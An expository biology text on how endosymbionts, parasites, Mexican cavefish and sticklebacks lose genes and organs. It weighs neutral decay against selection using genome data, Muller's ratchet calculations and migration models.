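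## Genome and organ loss in symbionts and parasites

A bacterium that lives inside an insect's cells is less likely to lose its helper than one in the sea, because the mother insect passes the bacteria to her eggs and her offspring provide for them as she did. These bacteria, called *endosymbionts*, have the smallest genomes of any bacteria. Many live in insects that feed on plant sap, which contains too little of the amino acids that animals cannot make. The bacteria make these amino acids, and the insect provides most of what the bacteria need.

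### The smallest genomes

*Buchnera* has lived in aphids for about 200 million years. In *Extreme genome reduction in Buchnera spp*, Gil, Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues compared *Buchnera* genomes from five aphid lineages and found that their sizes differed. Biologists had once thought that the genome shrank early and then stayed the same size. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* gives a range of 412,000 to 671,000 base pairs for *Buchnera* genomes. Symbionts in other insects have lost much more of their genomes.

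| Symbiont | Host | Base pairs | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera* | cedar aphid | 422,000 | 362 |
| *Carsonella* | a psyllid | 159,662 | 182 |
| *Nasuia* | aster leafhopper | 112,091 | 137 |
| *Vidania* | the planthopper *Malenia bosnica* | 52,460 | 62 |
| *Vidania* | a *Saccharosydne* planthopper | 50,141 | 68 |

*The 160-kilobase genome of the bacterial endosymbiont Carsonella* (2006) reports that genes fill 97% of the bacterium's genome and that many of them overlap. Carsonella has kept many genes for building proteins and making amino acids, but it lacks many others that biologists had considered essential for life.

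The two *Vidania* genomes are the smallest known outside mitochondria and chloroplasts, the cell structures that descend from bacteria. Michalik, Franco and colleagues found them in a survey of 149 planthopper species (*Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, 2026). Both bacteria still have most of the parts of the ribosome, which builds proteins, and a few parts of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. Their ancestor could make seven amino acids for the insect, but they can make only phenylalanine. Insects convert phenylalanine into tyrosine, which they use to harden and darken their outer skeleton.

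*E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, and *Vidania* genomes retain between two and eight of them. The smallest two genomes also lack the genes for every enzyme that attaches amino acids to the RNA molecules that carry them to the ribosome. The insects probably supply these enzymes, but Michalik and colleagues could not confirm this from their data.

These two genomes shrank independently, in groups of planthoppers that separated about 263 million years ago, yet they kept nearly the same genes. Michalik and colleagues suggest that the genomes may be as small as this partnership allows. Some mitochondria have only two genes for ribosomal RNA and two for proteins, so a symbiont could lose more genes if its host supplied more.

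### How symbionts lose genes

Life inside a host relaxes selection on many genes at once. An insect host supplies its symbiotic bacteria with nutrients and a stable environment, so they no longer need genes for finding food or surviving outside. Some hosts also supply proteins. Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe an aphid gene, acquired from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*, whose protein enters *Buchnera* cells.

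A second symbiont can also take over some of the first one's functions. In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* has the genes for the first steps in making the amino acid tryptophan, and a *Serratia* bacterium has the genes for the remaining steps. Two symbionts of a psyllid have independently evolved the same division of tryptophan production.

Drift is strong because a mother passes only some of her bacteria to each offspring. *Random Genetic Drift and Selective Pressures Shaping the Blattabacterium Genome* describes this bottleneck in every generation of cockroaches, although rapid growth afterwards can restore much of the lost variation. The bacteria also have little chance to exchange DNA with other strains, so a lost gene rarely returns. Michalik and colleagues found no gained genes in any of the planthopper symbionts they studied.

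Once a mutation disables a gene, further mutations erase it, because deletions remove more DNA than insertions add. This bias shortens the genome even if carrying less DNA brings no advantage. By contrast, biologists still disagree about whether selection or drift shrank the genomes of free-living ocean bacteria.

Much of the loss can happen soon after the bacteria start living inside a host. Martínez-Cano and colleagues cite an estimate that the symbiont of the rice weevil lost 55% of its genes in 28,000 years. Its genome still contains 1,771 pseudogenes alongside about 2,309 protein-coding genes. Mobile DNA makes up 18% of the genome and caused about a tenth of the inactivations by inserting itself into genes. The older symbionts have lost their mobile DNA.

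Selection may contribute more at this early stage, when some of the bacteria can still live outside a host, form large populations and exchange genes. Martínez-Cano and colleagues discuss the proposal that a predictable environment favours the loss of backup copies of genes. *E. coli* has two nearly identical versions of the enzyme transketolase, and *Buchnera* has one. But neutral decay would also remove backup copies first, because losing one does little harm, so either explanation could account for this pattern.

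### Muller's ratchet

Drift can also remove genes that are still useful, especially through Muller's ratchet, which may have affected *Prochlorococcus* when its population was small. In a model of the ratchet, each genome acquires an average of U new harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation reduces fitness by s. The individuals with the fewest of these mutations form the least-mutated class.

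To keep its numbers steady, this class must make up for the offspring that acquire new mutations. Only a share e^(−U) of its offspring have none, so its members must leave e^U times as many offspring as the average individual. They have exactly that advantage when the average individual carries U/s more harmful mutations than they do. The number of extra mutations then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, in which a share e^(−U/s) of individuals have none. In a population of N individuals, the expected size of the least-mutated class is therefore

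N·exp(−U/s).

The table uses U = 0.1, or one new harmful mutation for every ten genomes copied.

| Harm of each mutation (s) | Average number of extra mutations | Least-mutated class when N = 1,000 | Least-mutated class when N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | about 135 | about 135,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 | about 7 | about 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 10 | fewer than 1 | about 45 |

With s = 0.02 and a population of 1,000, the class with the fewest harmful mutations has only about seven members. Sooner or later, all seven lines will die out or acquire another harmful mutation. The best remaining individuals then carry one more harmful mutation than the previous best, and the process repeats. With recombination, the exchange of DNA between genomes, two individuals with different mutations could produce offspring with neither. Without recombination, only a rare mutation that exactly reverses the damage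 can restore the lost class. In the population of a million, the class has about 6,700 members and is much less likely to disappear by chance.

Mild mutations are the most dangerous in this model, because selection removes them less effectively, so more accumulate in each individual and fewer individuals have none. A mutation that disables a gene contributing 1% of fitness can therefore spread through the whole population and leave every member worse off. In Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, losing the ability to use ribose made them grow faster.

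Gene loss can also speed up or slow down the ratchet. If a bacterium loses DNA-repair genes and U doubles to 0.2, a population of 1,000 with s = 0.02 can no longer maintain a least-mutated class. A shrinking genome also has fewer genes left to damage, which lowers U. If U falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected size of the least-mutated class grows from seven to about 82. The formula assumes that all mutations are equally harmful and the population size is constant, so these numbers only illustrate the process.

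### Moran's evidence

Moran (1996), in *Accelerated evolution and Muller's rachet in endosymbiotic bacteria*, tested whether endosymbionts accumulate mildly harmful mutations. If they do, their genes should change faster than those of free-living relatives, and most of the extra changes should affect how the gene's product works.

Few sequences were available, so Moran used all the suitable ones she could find in a public database. According to *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, a ribosomal RNA gene had changed significantly faster in the symbionts of aphids, mealybugs, whiteflies and tsetse flies than in free-living bacteria. Several *Buchnera* genes also had more protein-altering changes than the same genes in relatives of *E. coli*, but about as many silent changes.

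A higher mutation rate alone would have increased both the changes that alter proteins and those that don't. So would selection for DNA with more of the letters A and T, another explanation that Moran considered. The excess of protein-altering changes therefore suggests that selection was failing to remove harmful mutations.

Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe a later challenge to this conclusion, in which other researchers argued that *Buchnera* mutates faster because it has lost repair genes, and that selection on its proteins is as effective as before. Mutation rates do seem to vary widely. *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages* reports that estimated rates of silent change in two genes differ about 100-fold between bacterial lineages. But the two explanations are compatible, since a higher mutation rate also speeds up the ratchet.

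Sridhar (2019), in *Revisiting Moran 1996*, interviewed Moran about how her 1996 paper had held up. Moran said that far more data now supported its general conclusion. She also said that some population geneticists had objected to her "muddiness" about the difference between the ratchet and drift. Drift can fix a mildly harmful mutation in any small population, with or without recombination. Fast protein change is good evidence that this has happened, but it does not directly show the ratchet, in which a population repeatedly loses its least-mutated class.

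*Buchnera* also makes unusually large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold. Moran suggested that this compensates for mutations that make proteins unstable, and experiments in other organisms have since shown that extra GroEL can hide the effects of such mutations. Her collaborator Paul Baumann doubted that harmful mutations were accumulating, since the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* seemed to work well. The extra GroEL might explain how it could work well despite these mutations.

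### Why the symbionts survive

Many symbionts have survived for more than 100 million years, although an unchecked ratchet should have driven them extinct. Allen, Light and colleagues (2009), in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, proposed that selection slows the ratchet by removing some mildly harmful mutations before they spread. Selection among the insects probably helps, because an insect whose bacteria no longer make a vital amino acid leaves few offspring, and those bacteria die with it.

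The ratio of protein-altering to silent changes (dN/dS) gives mixed evidence on whether selection is weaker in bacteria with smaller genomes. Martínez-Cano and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 pairs of bacteria in which species with smaller genomes had higher ratios, which suggests weaker selection. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* found the reverse among symbionts of lice. Across 297 genes that all the symbionts had kept, the ratio was lowest in the lineages that had changed most and had the smallest genomes. Perhaps selection becomes more effective as a genome shrinks because the remaining genes are the ones the bacterium or its host needs most.

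The planthopper symbionts fit this explanation. Most of them lost genes slowly, and the largest losses often coincided with changes in the insect's diet or in its other microbes. The *Saccharosydne* planthopper and *Malenia bosnica* both carry another bacterium with a largely complete set of genes for making amino acids. A cave-dwelling planthopper has the only *Vidania* in the survey that cannot make phenylalanine, perhaps because a cave insect needs a less hardened and pigmented skeleton. But Michalik and colleagues often found no replacement for the lost genes, and they may have missed microbes in parts of the body they did not sample.

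### The cost to the host and the replacement of symbionts

An insect that cannot live without its symbiont also suffers when the symbiont deteriorates. Moran told Sridhar that unstable symbiont proteins can limit the temperatures an insect tolerates and therefore where it can live. A smaller range means a smaller population and a greater risk of extinction. She thinks symbionts have probably contributed to the decline of some host lineages in this way, though this is hard to prove.

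In some cicadas, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, each with only some of the ancestral genes. The cicada needs all of these lineages to obtain what one bacterium used to provide, and maintaining them appears to burden the cicada. Michalik and colleagues mention this as a possible example of a decline that could end in the host's extinction.

An insect whose symbiont has deteriorated can acquire a new one. Moran lists weevils, aphids, scale insects, spittlebugs, cicadas and leafhoppers among the groups in which bacteria with healthier genomes have replaced old symbionts. In every planthopper that had lost both *Vidania* and its usual partner *Sulcia*, Michalik and colleagues found fungi from a group that normally kills insects. These replacements restore functions to the insect, but the old bacterium doesn't regain its genes. The new symbiont will probably deteriorate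 too, because it lives under the same conditions.

Some insects may stop needing their ancient symbionts. Certain leafhoppers switched from feeding on sap to feeding on the contents of plant cells, and researchers have linked this change of diet to the loss of the symbionts.

### Disease-causing bacteria

The leprosy bacterium, *Mycobacterium leprae*, has inactivated a large part of its genome without deleting it. Stewart Cole and colleagues, who published the sequence in 2001, counted about 1,600 working protein-coding genes and 1,100 pseudogenes in 3.3 million base pairs. The related tuberculosis bacterium has about 4,000 working genes in 4.4 million base pairs. *M. leprae* has lost many genes for breaking down nutrients, for respiration and for collecting iron. It lives inside human cells, which supply much of what it needs, and nobody has managed to grow it in an artificial medium.

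The large number of pseudogenes suggests neutral decay. By the energy accounting described earlier, selection can favour deleting 1,000 unused letters of DNA from a typical bacterium only if the effective population size is above about 500,000. Strains from different parts of the world are genetically very similar, which is consistent with a small population in the past. Selection may still have favoured silencing some of the genes, because active genes use more energy than silenced ones.

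*M. leprae* also has abilities that the tuberculosis bacterium lacks. A distinctive fatty molecule on its surface helps it attach to the cells that surround nerves, where it can survive and multiply.

Selection has a clearer role in *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe its loss of *speG*, a gene for an enzyme that modifies the compound spermidine. Without the enzyme, spermidine builds up and helps the bacterium survive the toxic chemicals inside the immune cells that swallow it. The benefit comes from losing the gene's function, and any energy saved is incidental.

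### Parasitic animals

Tapeworms have no mouth or gut at any stage of life. An adult lives in the intestine of another animal, which digests the food, and the worm absorbs nutrients through a living outer layer covered with microscopic projections. Their relatives, the flukes, have a similar outer layer but still have a gut. The absorbing surface therefore probably evolved first and made the gut unnecessary.

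Tapeworms have lost biochemical pathways too. Isheng Tsai and colleagues analysed four tapeworm genomes in 2013 and found that the worms cannot make their own fatty acids or cholesterol and have to take them from the host.

Without a gut to build, a tapeworm presumably has more energy to put into eggs, but nobody has measured this advantage. Thorny-headed worms, another group of intestinal parasites, lost the gut independently, but parallel loss alone doesn't prove selection, as the ribose deletions in *E. coli* showed. Tapeworms also gained structures that their free-living ancestors lacked. Most have suckers or hooks for holding on to the intestine, and many grow a long chain of segments, each with its own reproductive organs. A large tapeworm can release hundreds of thousands of eggs a day.

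*Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives in crabs. The adult female has no limbs, no gut and a much reduced nervous system. She consists mainly of a network of roots that absorbs nutrients from the crab's blood, and an egg-filled sac that emerges under the crab's abdomen. The larvae look like those of other barnacles and swim with jointed limbs, so the lineage still needs genes for building limbs. Evolution changed how the animal develops after it enters the crab, so the adult's simple form is a poor guide to how many genes the species has lost.

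Specialised larval organs let *Sacculina* inject a small mass of its cells into a crab. The parasite stops the crab from reproducing, and the crab then cares for the parasite's egg sac as if it held the crab's own eggs. Even infected males do this, and their abdomens grow wider, like a female's. The parasite's abilities to enter the crab and change its body and behaviour must have evolved under selection. Selection may also have favoured losing the adult limbs and gut, which would take energy to build and have no obvious use inside a crab, but direct evidence is lacking.

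The salmon parasite *Henneguya salminicola* is a myxozoan, a tiny relative of jellyfish. In 2020 Dayana Yahalomi and colleagues reported that it has lost its mitochondrial DNA, which biologists had thought every animal needed, and therefore cannot use oxygen to release energy from food as other animals do. They found mitochondrial DNA in a close relative, *Myxobolus squamalis*, using the same methods, so a fault in the methods is an unlikely explanation. Microscope images of stained DNA agreed with the sequencing.

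*H. salminicola*'s nuclear genes for respiration and for copying mitochondrial DNA are missing or survive only as pseudogenes. It still has structures that resemble mitochondria and many of the genes for their other functions. It probably lives where oxygen is scarce and gets its energy from the fish or from processes that don't use oxygen, but the source is uncertain. The pseudogenes suggest that selection stopped maintaining respiration, but they don't show whether losing it was an advantage.

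Myxozoans are parasitic relatives of jellyfish whose bodies have become simpler, but they have also gained new traits. Their ancestors' stinging cells became capsules that fire a thread and help the parasite attach to a host. Many myxozoans evolved a life cycle that alternates between fish and worms, with a different kind of spore for infecting each.

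## Eye loss in Mexican cavefish

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish that has working eyes and dark pigment in the streams of southern Texas and northeastern Mexico. It also lives in 33 known caves in three Mexican mountain ranges, where most of the fish are blind and pale. The surface and cave forms belong to one species and interbreed, both in the laboratory and in some of the caves. Biologists can therefore cross the two forms to find out which genetic changes removed the eyes, whereas they can't study the tapeworm's lost gut this way because they can't breed a tapeworm with its free-living ancestor.

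Charles Darwin knew of other blind cave animals, including a European salamander and a fish from Kentucky. He could not imagine how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark, so he wrote that "their loss may be attributed to disuse". *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) quotes this passage, which most biologists now read as an early version of the neutral decay explanation. The zoologist Horst Wilkens defended that explanation for the Mexican fish for about 50 years. Since the early 2000s, William Jeffery and others have argued that selection caused much of the eye loss.

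### How the eye degenerates

One day after fertilisation, a cavefish embryo has a developing eye with a lens and a slightly small, cup-shaped retina that lacks its lower part. Then the lens cells start to die. The retina keeps producing new cells, but these die before they mature, so the eye stops growing and sinks into its socket. In the adult, only a cyst covered by skin remains.

The lens controls much of this process. When researchers transplanted a lens from a surface fish into the eye of a cavefish embryo, the eye recovered its normal form (Jeffery 2020, *Astyanax surface and cave fish morphs*). The reverse transplant made the surface fish's eye degenerate. Cavefish therefore still have most of what they need to build an eye, and some crosses between different cave populations produce young that can see.

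Other cave vertebrates also start to grow eyes and then destroy them. Embryos of a Somalian cavefish have normal eyes for 36 hours and lose them within a month. In Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* (2025), the biologist Misty Riddle suggests that this may be the least disruptive way to become eyeless, because the early eye and brain develop together. Because cavefish still start building eyes, they probably save little energy on construction, and any large saving has to come later, from not maintaining them.

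### The cost of vision

Damian Moran, Rowan Softley and Eric Warrant measured the energy saved by losing vision in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015). They removed the brains and eyes of surface fish and cavefish and kept the organs alive by flushing them with artificial blood. The difference in oxygen use showed how much energy vision requires, as Susan Milius reported for *Science News*. This includes the energy used by the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. In a young fish weighing 1 gram, vision used 15% of resting metabolism. At 8.5 grams it used 5%, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

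Jeffery told Milius that he would have expected a larger difference if energy were a key driver of eye loss. The same team had already found a larger energy saving from the loss of the daily rhythm in metabolism. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) made both forms swim at a fixed speed and measured their oxygen use around the clock. Surface fish use more oxygen by day, even in constant darkness, but cavefish from Pachón cave don't. With each form in its natural light conditions, the cavefish used 27% less energy. That figure is for swimming fish, while the estimate of the energy used by vision is for resting fish, so the two can't simply be added.

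How much a saving of 5% to 15% matters depends on whether cavefish go hungry. Culver and colleagues point out that few studies have measured the food in these caves. Charles Breder, who observed the fish there more than anyone else in the early years, doubted that food was scarce. But conditions may have been different when the fish first settled in the caves, and fish can go hungry even when food is plentiful if it is hard to find in the dark.

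Cave-dwelling electric fish raise a similar doubt. *Eigenmannia*, a South American fish, finds its way by generating an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of its energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that a blind cave form produces stronger fields on average than its surface relatives. The researchers infer that the cave fish have enough food and that their eyes probably decayed without selection for saving energy. This inference is weak because an electric sense is useful in the dark and eyes aren't, so a fish might well keep its electric sense and still benefit from losing its eyes.

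### The direction of the genetic changes

Crosses between the two forms provide evidence that doesn't depend on energy. When researchers mate a cavefish with a surface fish and then breed the offspring with one another, the grandchildren inherit different mixtures of the two genomes. A stretch of DNA that tends to accompany small eyes must contain a gene that affects eye size. Geneticists call such a stretch a quantitative trait locus, or here a locus.

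In 2007 Protas and colleagues mapped loci for both eyes and pigment. At every eye or lens locus they detected, the cave variant made the eye or lens smaller, as Rétaux and Casane recount. At the loci for the number of pigment cells, some cave variants raised the number and others lowered it.

If mutations that enlarge the eye were as common as mutations that shrink it, drift should have left a cave population with some of each, while selection for smaller eyes would keep only those that shrink it. According to later work, this mapping found 12 eye loci. With even odds, the chance that the cave variants at all 12 would shrink the eye is 1 in 4,096. The consistent direction of the eye variants therefore suggests selection, and the mixed directions of the pigment variants suggest drift.

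Culver and colleagues object that mutations may not be equally likely to enlarge or shrink the eye. An eye has many parts that must fit together, so most random changes to it probably make it smaller or worse. If 90% of mutations shrink the eye, drift alone would produce 12 reductions out of 12 about 28% of the time. The mixed results at the pigment loci don't rule this out, since mutations may affect pigment cells in a more balanced way. In a later cross, reported in *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression*, Yoshizawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2012) mapped five eye loci and found one where the cave variant made the eye larger. Its effect was small, and they considered the locus unconfirmed.

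The evidence that drift caused pigment loss is also inconclusive. The albinism gene *oca2*, which also affects sleep, shows signs of positive selection in several cave populations. We would also expect mixed directions of effect if selection acted on another trait and changed pigment as a side effect.

### Larger senses and smaller eyes

Selection could also have reduced the eyes as a side effect of improving other senses. Cavefish have more taste buds and wider jaws than surface fish, which should help them feed in the dark. The gene *sonic hedgehog* (*shh*), which guides the development of many organs, is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos. When researchers raised its activity in surface fish, the fish grew more taste buds and larger jaws, and their eyes degenerated.

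This experiment shows that one change can have all these effects, but not that a change in *shh* itself caused them in the caves. None of the mapped eye loci lies at either of the fish's two *shh* genes. The responsible mutation could be in another gene that regulates *shh*, or the eyes could have shrunk mainly for other reasons.

Yoshizawa and colleagues therefore studied a different sense. Many cavefish swim towards a vibrating object, which in a cave may be prey. They detect the vibration with small organs in the skin called neuromasts. Some neuromasts are in the eye socket, where surface fish have none. In earlier experiments, fish with this behaviour caught more prey in the dark, so it is one of the few cavefish traits with a demonstrated benefit.

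The researchers bred 384 second-generation and 91 third-generation hybrids. Hybrids with smaller eyes tended to have more neuromasts in the socket (a correlation of −0.44) and a stronger attraction to vibration (−0.26). Two loci for the behaviour overlapped with two for socket neuromasts and with the two strongest loci for eye size. Those two eye-size loci accounted for about 17% of the variation in eye size, and all five eye-size loci together accounted for 40%.

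When the researchers raised *shh* activity in surface fish, the fish lost their eyes but gained neither the extra neuromasts nor the behaviour, so the neuromasts do not simply fill the space that a missing eye leaves. The overlap could still come from separate genes that lie close together. A typical locus in these studies contains hundreds of genes, and on one of the two chromosomes the overlap was only a narrow region. Selection for sensing vibration therefore accounts for at most part of the eye loss.

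### Sighted immigrants

Surface fish still enter some of the caves, especially during floods, and bring working eye genes with them. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) calculated how strong selection must be for blindness to evolve anyway.

Suppose that 12 genes affect the eye, that every fish has two copies of each, and that a fish with all 24 blindness variants has an advantage s over a fully sighted one. Each variant then contributes s/24. If a variant makes up a share q of the copies in the cave, selection raises that share by about q(1 − q) × s/24 per generation. Immigrants make up a share m of the adults. Hardly any of them carry the variant, so they lower its share by about m × q. The two effects balance when

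s/m = 24 / (1 − q).

The selection coefficient for blindness, s, must be 48 times the migration rate for blindness variants to make up half of the gene copies, and 240 times the migration rate for them to make up 90%. Estimates of migration into the caves range from one fish in 10,000 to one in 100 per generation.

| Immigrants per generation | s needed for 50% | s needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
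| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 2.4 |

Most of these values are high but not unheard of. Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates of 0.02 to 0.7 for variants that have swept through wild populations. The last value is hard to believe, because a blind fish would have to leave more than three times as many offspring as a sighted one.

The lowest value, an s of 0.005, is too optimistic for a different reason. It gives each variant an advantage of only 0.0002, which is below the drift limit of about 0.0004 to 0.001 for these caves' effective population sizes of 400 to 1,400. Selection would need an s of at least 0.009 to 0.03 to outweigh drift at each gene.

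The required s depends heavily on the number of genes involved and how they act. If a single gene controlled the eye and each copy of its blindness variant had the same effect, s would need to be only four times the migration rate. If the variant were recessive, s would need to be about 25 times the migration rate, because most copies of a rare recessive variant are in sighted carriers, where selection can't favour it.

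Neutral decay explains blindness far less well in this model. Without selection, blindness variants become the majority only if the migration rate is lower than the rate at which mutation disables the gene. The researchers put that mutation rate at about one in a million gene copies per generation, and the migration estimates are 100 to 10,000 times higher.

If using 5% to 15% less energy let blind fish leave 5% to 15% more offspring, which is a generous assumption, selection could offset the effect of one to three immigrants per thousand fish. In caves with more immigration, something else must have helped. Yet a laboratory comparison found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in light or darkness, although it should have detected an advantage of this size.

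Cartwright and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an idea the zoologist Ray Lankester had proposed about 90 years earlier. He suggested that fish with eyes swim towards the light and leave the cave, while blind fish stay and breed. This would affect the cave population in the same way as selection against eyes, even if sighted fish lived just as long and had just as many young. Even a 2% tendency to leave would make a noticeable difference. So the model supports strong selection for blindness, but that selection need not come from the resources an eye uses.

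Sótano del Toro, a cave where the surface and cave forms interbreed freely, gives some idea of what happens under heavy immigration. Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues (2024) measured 30 fish there for *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, ranging from eyeless to large-eyed. Fish with more disabled genes at six test loci had smaller eyes (a correlation of −0.91). The number of disabled genes mostly reflects how much cave ancestry a fish has, so these genes need not have caused the blindness. But the cave form has persisted despite a steady supply of surface genes, which is hard to explain without some selection in its favour.

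### The age of the cave populations

Older papers, and some fairly recent ones, assume that the fish entered the caves one to three million years ago. Cartwright and colleagues used two to three million years, or about 5 million generations. Later genetic studies give much younger dates. Culver and colleagues cite one that puts the split between surface and cave fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, or less than 100,000 years ago at two generations a year. Another study puts it as recently as 20,000 years ago. The conversion from generations to years is uncertain because the fish can breed at about six months in the laboratory but may take longer in a cave.

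Disabled vision genes provide a separate check on a cave population's age, since an old population should have many of them. The table gives the chance that a particular unused gene has been lost from the whole population. It uses the formula for neutral fixation that Culver and colleagues apply to Pachón cave, with an effective population size of 200 and no immigration.

| Time in the cave | If 1 copy in a million breaks per generation | If 1 copy in 100,000 breaks per generation |
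|---|---|---|
| 40,000 generations (20,000 years) | 4% | 32% |
| 175,000 generations (about 90,000 years) | 16% | 82% |
| 5 million generations (2.5 million years) | 99% | nearly 100% |

Policarpo and colleagues searched the genomes of 47 cavefish from four caves. Small mutations had disabled only 4 of 86 vision genes, and working versions of all four survived in every cave. Two larger deletions had removed all or part of three more genes, which encode light-sensitive proteins not used for seeing. Across the whole genome, there were 533 disabling mutations in 512 genes. Hardly any of these genes had two such mutations and none had three, as expected if decay began recently. Older species of blind cavefish have many more broken vision genes.

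The count is probably too low, since the researchers discarded doubtful mutations and looked only at parts of genes that other fish share. Immigrant fish also keep bringing in working copies, which slows the decay. In Curva, a cave that appears completely isolated, every fish carried all seven disabled variants detected there. Even so, almost every unused vision gene should have been lost after 5 million generations, and the fish have lost far fewer, so the younger dates fit much better.

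The shorter history weakens the case that neutral decay alone explains the eye loss. If each of the 12 eye loci is one gene, 175,000 generations is enough to lose about two of them at the lower mutation rate and ten at the higher one. With 40,000 generations, the expected loss falls to less than one gene at the lower rate and about four at the higher. Variants already present in the surface population could have sped up the loss, but decay would still have to be fast and the caves well isolated.

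Selection takes much less time. By the approximation used earlier, a variant with an advantage of 0.001 spreads through a population of 1,000 in about 15,000 generations, or under 8,000 years, if immigration doesn't slow it. The measurements of energy use and the directions of the loci's effects don't depend on the date.

The argument from immigration depends on uncertain estimates of migration. These estimates are based partly on genetic variants that surface and cave fish share, but populations also share variants if they separated recently, and Policarpo and colleagues warn that the two causes are hard to tell apart. If the cave populations separated recently, some of the estimates may be too high, and blindness may have needed weaker selection than Cartwright and colleagues calculated. Culver and colleagues cite one analysis of real genomes in which a selection coefficient of 0.01 was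 enough.

Evidence from parallel evolution is also weaker than it once seemed. Many studies assumed that fish had invaded different caves independently and lost their sight each time, so they counted each cave as a separate trial. Policarpo and colleagues found many disabled genes that fish from several caves share and that none of 234 surface fish carried at the sites they tested. They conclude that the populations of two mountain ranges, Sierra de El Abra and Sierra de Guatemala, descend from one colonisation, and those of the third, around Micos, from another. Some later changes were independent, since fish from Pachón and Molino caves have different mutations in *oca2*, but fish in two caves may have similar eyes because they inherited them from the same cave-dwelling ancestors.

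### Flies kept in the dark

In 1954 Syuiti Mori of Kyoto University began breeding the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in constant darkness, and his successors continued the line, now called Dark-fly. In 2012 Minako Izutsu and colleagues published its genome, which they had sequenced after 57 years and about 1,400 generations. The flies still had eyes. They laid more eggs in darkness than in light, and 28 of their genes, including one for a light receptor, contained a mutation that cuts the protein short.

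The flies' surviving eyes are only weak evidence against either explanation of the cavefish. Over 1,400 generations, the chance that neutral decay removes any given gene is at most about 1%, even at the higher mutation rate in the table. A new mutation with a 1% advantage would take about that long just to spread. Cavefish have had at least 28 times as many generations if the youngest date is right. The flies also live in containers of food, so they gain less than a cavefish would from better senses for finding it. With only one such line of flies, it is also hard to tell adaptation to darkness from chance.

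### Selection and decay together

Like Culver and colleagues, Rétaux and Casane conclude that drift and both direct and indirect selection against the eye contributed to its loss. The 2024 genomes fit this view. The fish went blind while nearly all of their vision genes still worked, which points to selection or to a few changes in gene regulation. The broken genes that have begun to accumulate include more vision genes than chance would predict, as they should if selection no longer maintains sight.

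The balance between selection and drift may also shift as a population ages. Sumner-Rooney argues in *The kingdom of the blind* that selection is strongest just after an animal moves into the dark, when it still has a full-sized eye but gets no benefit from it. As the eye shrinks, shrinking it further saves less, and drift becomes relatively more important. Drift takes many generations to have a visible effect, so selection may seem to dominate in the Mexican fish partly because their populations are young.

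Research on other cavefish has reached a similar view, but with weaker evidence. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches*, published in December 2025, found that vision genes were less active and smell genes more active in the brain of a blind Chinese loach. The researchers attribute the decrease in vision gene activity partly to neutral decay and the increase in smell gene activity to selection. Gene activity alone can't distinguish decay from selection, because a gene may become inactive through a random mutation or because inactivity saves energy.

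A firmer answer for the Mexican fish depends on finding the genes. When Jeffery reviewed the field in 2020, researchers had identified the responsible gene at only one eye locus. That gene, *cbsa*, affects the blood vessels that supply the growing eye. Six cave populations have a mutation at the same place in the DNA that controls it. Pachón and Tinaja share one mutation and Molino has another, so the site may simply mutate often.

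## Armour and flight after predators disappear

Researchers have confirmed only one of the genes behind eye loss in cavefish, but they have known the main gene behind armour loss in the threespine stickleback (*Gasterosteus aculeatus*) since 2005. They have also watched sticklebacks lose their armour year by year. Sticklebacks in the sea have 30 to 36 bony plates along each side. As the ice sheets melted within the last 20,000 years, sticklebacks settled in new lakes and streams along northern coasts, and most of their descendants there have fewer than ten plates.

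A stickleback's plates help most once a predator has caught it. A fully plated fish suffers less injury from a trout's teeth and is more likely to get away. But the plates may slow a fish trying to dodge an attack. Dodging works better near the shore of a lake, where a fish can dart into the weeds, than in the open sea, where it has nowhere to hide. Lakes also often have fewer predatory fish, though seldom none.

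### An old variant in new lakes

*Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles* (Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues, 2005) traced the difference in plates to the gene *Ectodysplasin*, or *Eda*, which vertebrates need to grow hair, teeth and scales. Researchers later found that low-plated fish from distantly related populations share a single-letter change in DNA that controls where the gene is active. The change reduces the gene's activity in the developing plates.

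Most lake sticklebacks inherited the low-plated variant of *Eda* from marine ancestors rather than evolving it independently. Over most of the genome, sticklebacks are most similar to their geographical neighbours, but around *Eda*, low-plated fish from distant lakes are more similar to one another than to nearby marine fish (Aguirre, Reid and colleagues, 2022, *Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback*). The variant is about 2 million years old, far older than the lakes, and makes up about 1% of the *Eda* copies in the sea.

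A fish generally needs two copies of the variant to be low-plated. If marine fish mate at random, only one in 10,000 has two, so biologists hardly ever see low-plated fish in the sea, the geneticist David Kingsley told The Scientist for *Eda controls stickleback armor*. Selection there therefore has little chance to remove the variant. Many marine sticklebacks also swim into fresh water to breed, and some mate with the residents, producing hybrids that replenish the variant in the sea.

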